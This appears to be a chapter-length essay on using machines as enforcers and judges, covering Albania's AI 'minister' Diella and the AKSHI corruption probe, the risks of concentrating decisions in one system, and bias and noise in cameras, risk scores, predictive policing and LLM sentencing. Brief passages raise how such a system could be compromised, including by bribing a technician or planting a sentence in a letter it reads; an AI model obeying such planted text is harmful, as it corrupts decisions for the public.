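In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella was to manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts, and Rama said it would help make them "100% free of corruption".

A tender resembles a court case, although awarding contracts is neither policing nor judging. Rival parties submit documents, an official decides between them under published criteria, and the losers can appeal. Officials who run tenders also face larger temptations than most judges.

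Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), an EFE news agency report published by ABC Color. When parliament met to approve the cabinet, two large screens showed a pre-recorded video of the avatar, a woman in traditional dress. The script included the line "I have no personal ambitions or interests" and a promise of decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

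Rama also pointed out that Diella has no cousins and so can't practice the nepotism common in Albania, as Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports. Diella is plainly incorruptible in this first sense. But at a conference in Berlin the next month, Rama added half jokingly, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father," according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). An official who evaluates government contracts sometimes has to be disloyal to the head of the government, so a minister like the one in Rama's joke would not be incorruptible in the second sense.

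#### What Diella does

Diella's planned role is much smaller than the announcement suggested. DESIblitz reports that it is meant to help officials at four stages of a tender: drafting the terms of reference, setting the criteria for who may bid, fixing a maximum price and checking the bidders' documents. A human expert signs off on its recommendations at every stage, so its role on the scale of delegation is advising and drafting.

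Even that had apparently not begun a year later. In September 2026, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. So Albania has not yet shown whether an AI system can keep tenders honest.

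#### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors allege that officials at the agency rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group, which obtained contracts worth tens of millions of euros.

Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the director and her deputy of favouring certain companies through unlawfully drawn criteria. They regard two businessmen as key figures and accuse them of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. They also accuse a former deputy director of the Tirana police of taking part in the group.

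The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, added allegations in August 2026. According to the summary in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors say officials received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

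These are all accusations, and no source reports a conviction. In August, IntelliNews wrote that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but that nobody had yet been indicted. Authorities have seized more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Tirana Times reported that police arrested one of the two businessmen in Durrës on 26 August, after he had been wanted for months. By early October, the High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report twice a month and a ban on leaving the country, and Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* still described her as under investigation.

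#### Was Diella itself corrupt?

According to the EFE report, there is no sign so far that anyone used Diella's platform for wrongdoing. The OCCRP's account supports this, since the contracts under suspicion do not include Diella's development.

Some of the press has nevertheless said the opposite. Watson's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin «Diella» muss vor Gericht* cites the Swiss newspaper NZZ for its claim that the "allegedly corrupt AI minister" illegally diverted an estimated 5 to 10 million euros. This is hard to believe, because officials were still writing the system's specifications for tender work in 2026. Kosmo attributes the misdirected millions to the agency's two heads, which fits the prosecutors' accusations far better. Watson also dates Diella's presentation to autumn 2024, a year too early.

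Sula (2026) makes a different accusation in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle funds. Opposition politicians say much the same. The charges reported against AKSHI's officials concern rigged tenders and don't settle whether the government promoted Diella to hide embezzlement.

In early December 2025, a Croatian satirical site joked that police had arrested the AI minister, Diella, for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoins. *How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) traces how a Russian propaganda network republished the joke as news in several languages. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, then cited it at a meeting with Vladimir Putin as proof of the dangers of AI. About two weeks after the joke appeared, prosecutors announced the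 real investigation of AKSHI, which made the false story look more plausible.

#### Would a working Diella have stopped the alleged scheme?

If the prosecutors are right about everything, much of the scheme would have passed unnoticed even if Diella had been checking AKSHI's tenders all along. A machine that faithfully applies criteria an official wrote to suit one company will pick that company. The kidnappers had no need to frighten the decision-maker, because they could make a rival drop his appeal by threatening to kill him, and the file would show only that he had dropped it.

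Diella could have helped at an earlier stage. A system that drafts the criteria for bidders, or compares them with those of similar tenders, might detect that only one firm in the country can meet them. But a human expert would still have signed off on the result, and in AKSHI's own tenders that expert might have reported to the officials now under suspicion.

Those officials also ran the agency that built Diella. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, asked whether its creators could have set it up to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). Nobody has reported evidence that they did. Hoxhaj also noted, in a New York Times article reposted by Alfapress, that the government had not interfered with the investigation,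 and he saw the exposure of the accused as a somewhat hopeful sign.

DESIblitz quotes Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, as saying that "everything is technically logged and monitored". Logs would be an advantage over a conversation in a restaurant, which leaves no record. But if only AKSHI keeps them, they wouldn't protect the public from AKSHI itself. An outside auditor would need a separate copy of the logs, along with the instructions and software in use on the day of each decision. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

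#### The Constitutional Court's answer

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that these provisions were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and were not general rules that it could review in this kind of case. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

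DW reported that the avatar's script in parliament included the words "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." But the court described Diella as a platform for processing data in tenders, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* explains that an AI tool can't take over a public power that the law gives to an official, so the official remains answerable for how he uses it.

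Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* reports that the judges also called for human oversight, cybersecurity, and a way to suspend such a system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data. The court seems right to have asked who can interfere with the machine and who can turn it off, rather than relying on its lack of personal interests. EFE had reported in September that the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Under the ruling, responsibility falls on whichever official holds the power in question, but a company that loses a tender may still have trouble finding out who that is.

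### A thousand officers or one system

Diella was supposed to take over every tender in the country. Concentrating decisions this way changes the risk of corruption even if the average amount of corruption stays the same.

Suppose that 1,000 officers each decide 100 cases a year, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of being bought. If an officer is bought, all 100 of her decisions are for sale. The state could replace the officers with one system that decides all 100,000 cases and also has a 1 percent chance of falling under a briber's control. The expected number of decisions for sale is the same:

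- Officers: 1,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 1,000 decisions.
- System: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 decisions.

But the two arrangements distribute corruption differently over time. In a typical year, about ten of the officers are corrupt. The chance that none are is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that more than twenty are is below 1 in 500. The police force is therefore practically certain to have some corruption, but not much. The system is completely clean in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year every decision can be bought.

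The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about 315 decisions for the officers and about 9,950 for the system. Which is preferable depends on whether harm grows in proportion to the number of corrupt decisions. A hundred corrupt fines are perhaps a hundred times as bad as one. But when every decision is for sale, no honest officers are left to investigate the others or hear complaints, so the harm is probably much more than proportional.

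The example is too kind to the officers in one respect. Officers who share a station, a commander and a set of habits don't become corrupt independently. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the corrupt share among n officers, each with probability p, is

p(1 − p) × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)].

With ρ = 0 this gives the standard deviation for independent officers, and with ρ = 1 the officers are as risky as the single system. A correlation of just 0.1 makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as for independent officers. In a force where commanders demand a share of every bribe, the correlation may be much higher, and then replacing the officers with one system loses little protection.

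The assumption that the system also has a 1 percent chance is doubtful too, since the true chance could be higher or lower. Criminals will spend more to get into the system than to buy one officer, as Volokh's warning about hackers implies. But the state can guard the one system with the money it used to spend on watching 1,000 officers. Someone who gets in also may not want to change every decision. A contractor who wants to win one tender has good reason to leave the others alone, because a single odd result attracts less attention than many would. In that case the expected number of corrupt decisions would be well below 1,000, but the corruption would be harder to discover.

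The state can reduce the risk by requiring two separate systems to agree before anyone can, for example, cancel a fine. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000. But two systems that run on the same model, or that the same agency maintains, are not independent. Bribing one technician, or planting the right sentence in a letter, may compromise both.

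## Impartiality

A machine that nobody has bribed or tampered with can still treat some people worse than others. An enforcer or judge is impartial if it decides without regard to who the parties are, except where the law makes that relevant. A judge who sentences a sixteen-year-old more lightly than an adult is still impartial where the law requires it. An enforcer that considers a driver's race when setting a speeding fine is not impartial, because no traffic code makes race relevant to the fine.

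Impartiality is different from accuracy, though people often confuse them. Suppose an officer stops only Black drivers, all of whom were speeding. His tickets are accurate, but he is partial because he ignores white drivers who go just as fast. A speed camera that adds 5 km/h to every reading is inaccurate but impartial, because it makes the same error for every driver.

Impartiality doesn't guarantee equal outcomes between groups. If men speed more often than women, an impartial camera will fine more men. Unequal totals are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove partiality, and equal totals don't rule it out, since an officer could produce them by fining women at lower speeds than men.

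### How a machine without feelings can be partial

A camera has no feelings about drivers, but a machine can still be partial if it learns from biased records. If officers have spent years ticketing Black drivers at speeds they tolerated in white drivers, the records will show more offences by Black drivers, and a program trained on them will rate Black drivers as riskier. Deleting race from the records may not help much, because a name or home address can also indicate race.

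A program can mislead a court because of what it predicts, even when every record is correct. The court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but nobody has a list of undetected offences, so developers usually train risk scores to predict a new arrest or conviction. If two people sell the same drugs and the police patrol only one of their streets, a score may correctly predict that only one of them will be arrested, but a judge would be wrong to conclude that this person is more dangerous.

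Impartiality also depends on where the state puts its sensors. If a city installs all its cameras in one district, each camera may treat every car alike, but the people who drive there will get most of the fines. An engineer who tested only the cameras' software would miss this disparity.

### Cameras compared with police officers

For speeding, the evidence in favour of machines is quite strong. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared speed cameras with police officers in Chicago. It used mobile phone GPS data from 46 million trips to estimate who drives on each road, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). It then compared these estimates with about 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets.

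The camera tickets matched the mix of drivers on the road much more closely than the police stops did. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 percent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 percent of the police stops. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half of the camera tickets but made up less than 20 percent of the stops. David Levinson, one of the researchers, reports these figures in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (2024) and concludes that cameras "don't have racial bias".

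That slightly overstates the findings. Black drivers still got somewhat more camera tickets than their share of the road would predict. Levinson's co-author Nebiyou Tilahun doesn't know why, but suggests that a factor the team didn't examine, such as drivers' age, may explain it, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. The researchers also had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhood to which the city mailed the ticket, whereas police reports state it. A group's share of the road may also differ from its share of speeding, so a defender of the police could say that officers stop more Black drivers because more of them drive too fast.

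The ride-share company Lyft receives each driver's location and speed every ten seconds. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) matched these data for 222,838 drivers in Florida with the state's records of speeding violations. At the same speed, drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a citation. They also paid fines 23 to 34 percent higher, as Beckwith reports in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*.

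*Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) reports that researchers found no significant difference between minority and white drivers in accidents or repeat offences. Justin Holz, a co-author of the study, therefore concludes that at least some officers prefer to enforce the law against minorities, rather than stopping them more often because they believe they are more dangerous.

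The sample was huge but contained only about 1,400 speeding citations, since Lyft drivers have good reason to avoid tickets. Results may differ for other drivers and in other states. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten American cities and reports that, after adjusting for how people drove, police on average made more speeding stops in areas with more non-white residents. The pattern was strong in Mesa, Arizona, but reversed in Houston. Cameras would improve impartiality less in a city whose officers are already fairly impartial.

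Aggarwal and colleagues' result makes the Chicago comparison more convincing, although they didn't study camera tickets. It shows that officers can treat drivers differently at identical speeds. A camera with a fixed threshold can't do this on the basis of race, because race isn't among its inputs.

However, Illinois law requires people to review every recording from Chicago's cameras. The camera company's staff make a first decision and the city's finance department makes the final one. In 2019 they judged only 28 percent of speed-camera recordings to be enforceable violations. So the comparison is between officers at the roadside and cameras whose human reviewers never meet the driver. Part of the improvement may come from removing the meeting between officer and driver, much as online tax filing reduced bribery in Tajikistan.

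### Who ends up paying

The review figures come from *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), which Chicago commissioned after early research showed that mainly Black ZIP codes received the most camera tickets. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that city officials had known of the disparity since at least April 2020.

Sutton and Tilahun counted tickets by the neighbourhood where the car's owner lived. Between 2016 and 2019, neighbourhoods averaged from 0.07 to 0.94 speeding tickets per household per year, and most of those with the highest rates had Black majorities. Having more cameras nearby did not by itself explain these higher rates.

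A camera's exact location seems to matter more. All else being equal, a red-light camera within 350 feet of a freeway issued about 170 percent more tickets than one farther away. These cameras made up 12.8 percent of all red-light cameras but issued 32 percent of the tickets. In majority-Black areas, 21.2 percent of red-light cameras were this close to a freeway, about twice the share in areas that were majority white or had no Black or Latino majority.

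These findings are compatible with the road-by-road comparison, which shows who gets a ticket among drivers on a given road. The household figures also depend on how much people drive and which cameras they have to pass. A camera can be impartial towards everyone who passes it and still be part of a system that burdens one group more heavily.

The burden may be justified. *Balancing Safety and Equity in Traffic Enforcement* (Bernal, Horiike and Mills, 2025) found that Oakland's choice of camera sites was strongly associated with crashes, rather than with race, income or age alone. People who live near a dangerous road may pay more fines but also be safer because of the camera. According to Streetsblog's *When Speed Cameras Are Racist* (2022), Chicago's cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and serious crashes by 15 percent between 2015 and 2017, and critics accused ProPublica of playing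 down this benefit. They also pointed out that ProPublica's reporters knew the racial make-up of ZIP codes but not the race of individual drivers.

Flat fines raise a different problem, because they weigh more heavily on the poor even when a camera applies them impartially. In the years Sutton and Tilahun studied, a Chicago driver who exceeded the limit by 11 miles per hour or more owed $100 after a first warning. That is a fifth of a week's pay for someone who earns $500 a week and 2 percent for someone who earns $5,000. An officer might let a poor driver off, which a camera won't do. The remedy is to change the fine rather than the camera. Washington, D.C., for example, planned a trial in 2025 that would halve a low-income driver's first speed-camera ticket, according to Smith (2025), writing for the Vision Zero Network, a road-safety group.

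### Why fairness measures conflict

Risk scores are harder to make fair than speed cameras, because a camera measures something that has already happened, while a score predicts what people will do and is often wrong. Even a carefully built score that satisfies one reasonable definition of fairness will violate another.

Suppose a program flags defendants it predicts will reoffend, and it assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 50 percent reoffend, and in the second 20 percent do. The program seems to treat the groups alike because in each one it flags 70 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

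| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70 percent) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 583 | 233 |
| People wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 47 percent | 12 percent |

Someone in the first group who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the second group. No prejudice is needed to produce this gap. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the program catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is

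*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The program has the same *c* and *v* in both groups, so the result depends on *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The gap disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, if the program never flags anyone wrongly, or if it catches nobody.

The developers could equalize the false alarm rates, but they would have to give up something else. If they lowered the first group's rate to 12 percent and still wanted 60 percent of flagged people to be reoffenders, the program could flag only about 146 people in that group and would catch 17.5 percent of its reoffenders instead of 70 percent. If they lowered the rate but still caught 70 percent, about 86 percent of the people flagged in the first group would have to be reoffenders, compared with 60 percent in the second. That would take a much better predictor, and a flag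 would then indicate a higher chance of reoffending in the first group than in the second.

This conflict was central to a dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the score had rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because they used different measures and recorded reoffending was higher among the Black defendants. Researchers soon proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can treat them equally on both measures.

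Northpointe's measure is arguably closer to impartiality as defined here. A judge who applies one threshold to everyone disregards the defendant's group, while equalising false alarms may require a higher threshold for one group than for the other. But this defence holds only if reoffending is recorded equally well in both groups. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders, as the Florida speeding data suggest they sometimes are, part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing. Defendants from the two groups with the same rating could then be equally likely to be caught again but not equally likely to reoffend.

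Any judge, human or machine, who predicts reoffending imperfectly in groups with different reoffending rates will produce unequal false alarm rates or some other inequality between the groups. With software, a legislature can at least see the figures in advance and decide which inequality it prefers.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A program that chooses where police patrol can influence the data it later learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, then ran PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, on police records. When they added the crimes found on simulated patrols to the program's data, it kept sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

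Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why this can happen. They imagined one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

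If crime is equally common in both areas, the program never detects this. The long-run share of patrols settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely.

Unequal crime rates make things worse. If the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, in the long run all the patrols go to the second area, even though the difference is small and every recorded crime really happened.

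Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the first should get about 48 percent of the patrols. The formula of Ensign and colleagues gives it about 46 percent if reports and crimes discovered by patrols carry equal weight, but about 38 percent if reports carry a tenth of the weight. The danger therefore depends heavily on the kind of crime, because burglary victims usually call the police but drug buyers do not.

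PredPol's defenders rely on this difference. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a Los Angeles experiment that used reported burglaries and car thefts rather than arrests. Each day officers received a map with twenty small target areas. Either the algorithm or a human crime analyst was randomly assigned to choose the areas, and the officers didn't know which. The share of Black and Latino people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but crime there was also higher, and the number of arrests per crime did not rise.

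The experiment is reassuring about replacing analysts with this algorithm. It provides little evidence about whether either is impartial, since both could have sent officers to the same over-policed streets, and the experiment counted arrests but not stops or searches. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several researchers who wrote an earlier paper on the Los Angeles trial had a financial stake in PredPol.

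The researchers also did not look for a feedback loop over long-term use, as Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Their own study used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, and compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where past crimes cluster. In most scenarios, PredPol was on average both more accurate and fairer between Black and white neighbourhoods. But by most measures its bias also grew faster, so it might have lost its lead in a longer simulation.

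The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only records of aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones, such as Canton and Mount Vernon, when it used records of all crimes. A city therefore can't assume that it will get Oakland's result, or that a program that passed a test with one kind of record will pass with another.

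Crime reports are also biased. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which a program predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crimes. These districts would get less protection than they needed. People who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, so their distrust could leave them less protected.

### Changing only the defendant

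LLMs can learn partiality from almost anything people have written, so its source is hard to trace. But researchers can test for it by giving an LLM the same case twice and changing only who the defendant is.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs sentence impartially, using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 details that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, and whether the court broadcast the trial. If a detail can be legally relevant to a crime, as occupation can be to bribery, they excluded that crime when testing that detail. They changed one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions of the facts, and asked 16 LLMs for a prison sentence. Because the versions they compared differed in only one detail, the seriousness of the crime couldn't explain a difference in the sentences.

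When someone tests this many details, some will appear to matter by chance. The researchers made 96 comparisons for each model, so at a significance level of 10 percent they would expect roughly ten false findings. They then calculated how likely chance alone was to produce as many significant results as they found. By this test, 14 of the 15 models in the main experiment were biased. The calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful because they reuse the same judgments, but that assumption is unlikely to explain the results for nearly all the models.

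When a detail affected the sentence, the models often showed the same biases as human judges. They tended to give women shorter sentences and people with rural household registration longer ones. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. Changing the personal characteristics of the human judge named in the file also changed the sentence in some models, although those characteristics are irrelevant when a model is the judge.

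The size of these effects matters as much as their number, because even a small bias can be statistically significant when every case is compared with a matched copy. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the sentence, so an effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5 percent longer, or three extra months on a five-year term. The models also made large ordinary errors, missing the real sentence by about 65 months on average.

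Changing a detail altered the output in 15 to 18 percent of cases (the paper gives both figures). Not all of these changes are bias, since LLMs can give different answers to identical questions. Models with more random answers showed fewer detectable biases, probably because the randomness hid them, so an LLM that seems impartial in such a test may just be inconsistent.

The writer Elie Mystal argues that AI will be "just as biased as real judges" because it can only reproduce the racism already in the justice system (Mystal 2026, *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*). Hu and colleagues' results give this some support. The models whose sentences came closest to real ones also showed the most bias, and newer or larger models were not reliably fairer. But most of the models they tested were small or medium-sized, all the cases came from China, and much stronger models were in use by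 late 2026.

Mystal's claim also doesn't fit speed cameras, which aren't trained on past judgments. Even for LLMs, it leaves out that they are easier to test for bias than human judges. A judge would notice if she were asked to sentence the same man twice, once as a farmer and once as a banker, but an auditor can run that test on an LLM thousands of times. Mystal objects that these products are closed and that their owners can alter them in secret. An auditor can still swap details in a case file without seeing the code, though she needs permission to run the exact version that the court uses and has to repeat the test whenever the company changes it.

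## Consistency and speed

Impartiality requires that a decision not depend on who the parties are. Consistency also requires the same decision on the same relevant facts, regardless of which official hears the case or on what day. MacIntosh's random judge is impartial but not consistent.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, a speed camera that adds 5 km/h to every reading is consistent and impartial, but it overstates every driver's speed.

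### Bias and noise

Suppose the right sentence for a certain crime is 24 months. Each actual sentence misses this by some number of months. Bias is the average miss, and noise is the scatter of the sentences around their own average, measured by the standard deviation. A common way to combine the two is to square every miss and take the average, which gives the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

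The identity holds because each miss is the bias plus that sentence's distance from the average sentence. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero across the sentences because their distances from the average add up to zero.

| | Average sentence | Standard deviation | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 24 months | 8 months | 0 | 64 | 64 |
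| Machine that always gives 33 months | 33 months | 0 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Machine that always gives 28 months | 28 months | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

By this measure, the machine that always gives 28 months does much better than judges who are right on average, even though its sentence is always wrong. A perfectly consistent machine does better than these judges whenever its bias is below eight months.

Squaring the errors builds in value judgments. It gives one sentence that is 16 months too long the same weight as four that are each 8 months too long, and it treats leniency and severity as equally bad. Someone who thinks excessive imprisonment is much worse than leniency could prefer the human judges, who over-punish perhaps half of the offenders, to the 28-month machine, which over-punishes all of them.

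A court can also reduce noise without a machine. If four judges decide independently and the court averages their sentences, noise² falls from 64 to 16. This equals the error of the 28-month machine and involves no bias, but it takes four times as many judges.

Researchers can measure noise in sentencing by giving one case to many judges. Bias is harder to measure because they must first agree on the correct sentence, which nobody can look up in a real case. A consistent machine therefore does well on the noise test, which is the easier one to run.

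### How much human judges vary

In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same 20 case files and asked for sentences. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. A larger study in 1981 asked 208 federal judges to sentence the same hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average, according to *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Both studies used cases on paper and predate the federal sentencing guidelines that Congress ordered in 1984, so they are weak evidence of how much judges' sentences differ today.

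Real cases assigned to judges at random can also show how much the judges differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, notes that studies of asylum cases assigned this way found extreme differences. In the best known of these studies, *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues found that Colombians who applied for asylum in Miami won 5 percent of the time before one judge and 88 percent of the time before another in the same building.

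*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) examined rulings by French appeal judges, who have wide discretion over where children live after their parents separate. It compared models trained on a single judge's past rulings with a general model trained on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models scored up to 93 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy, while the general model scored 83 despite learning from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge models did not work well for other judges. These results would be unlikely if the judges all applied a common rule, though part of the difference may arise because judges in different regions see different families.

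The most famous study in this field, by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), is also among the least secure. It examined more than 1,000 Israeli parole rulings and found that prisoners won about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session, almost never at the end, and about 65 percent again after the judges had eaten. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often anyway, last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch would produce part of the decline, because favourable rulings take longer. Hunger may have some effect on rulings, but the study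 is poor evidence that the effect is anywhere near this large.

### Do magistrates already follow formulas?

If each judge applied a simple formula, replacing judges with software might change little. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates either released defendants on a personal bond, which costs nothing up front, or set cash bail.

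For each magistrate, the researchers looked for short decision trees, flowcharts of questions such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and type of charge. About 18 percent of the decisions fitted none of the good trees. They read the records of 100 of these and found form errors, facts from outside the county and details that the database lacked, such as how violent an assault had been. They dropped all such decisions and fitted one small tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, it reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

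Dropping cases as noise makes the magistrates look more formulaic than they are. A tree that reproduces 85 percent of the remaining decisions accounts for only about 70 percent of a typical caseload. In some of the dropped cases, the magistrate had noticed something that a formula would miss, and a machine enforcer would have to decide those cases too.

Manchanda and colleagues also compared pairs of similar cases. The same magistrate decided both cases the same way about 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. The decision trees for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

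The gap between 76 and 55 percent is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers had already removed decisions that didn't fit each magistrate's own pattern. The 55 percent is also hard to interpret. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so two rulings picked at random would agree about 71 percent of the time. The matched pairs must therefore have differed from the full caseload. Still, the finding that magistrates have different habits fits the asylum and custody studies.

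A county that wanted to automate these decisions would therefore have 21 formulas to choose from. Any of them would make bail consistent, but would also turn one magistrate's view of, say, young defendants into policy for everyone. Manchanda and colleagues would rather use the formulas to show magistrates where they disagree with each other than to automate the decisions.

### The bail study of 2018 and later work

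Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known case for favoring an algorithm over judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a program on bail decisions in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In simulations, the program could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. It also reduced racial disparities.

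The researchers could see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. They couldn't assume the two groups were alike, since a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a threat in the courtroom.

Cases were assigned to judges by chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was known. The program then chose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the strict judges, and the researchers compared its results with those of the strict judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

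The judges ranked risk poorly. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent, and they put too much weight on the current charge. *Man and machine* reports that a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did. It presumably learned their common errors along with their good sense, so its advantage probably came from removing random variation from their decisions.

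Later studies are less favourable to full delegation. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), also summarised in *Man and machine*, used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes. Whether it should decide every case depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

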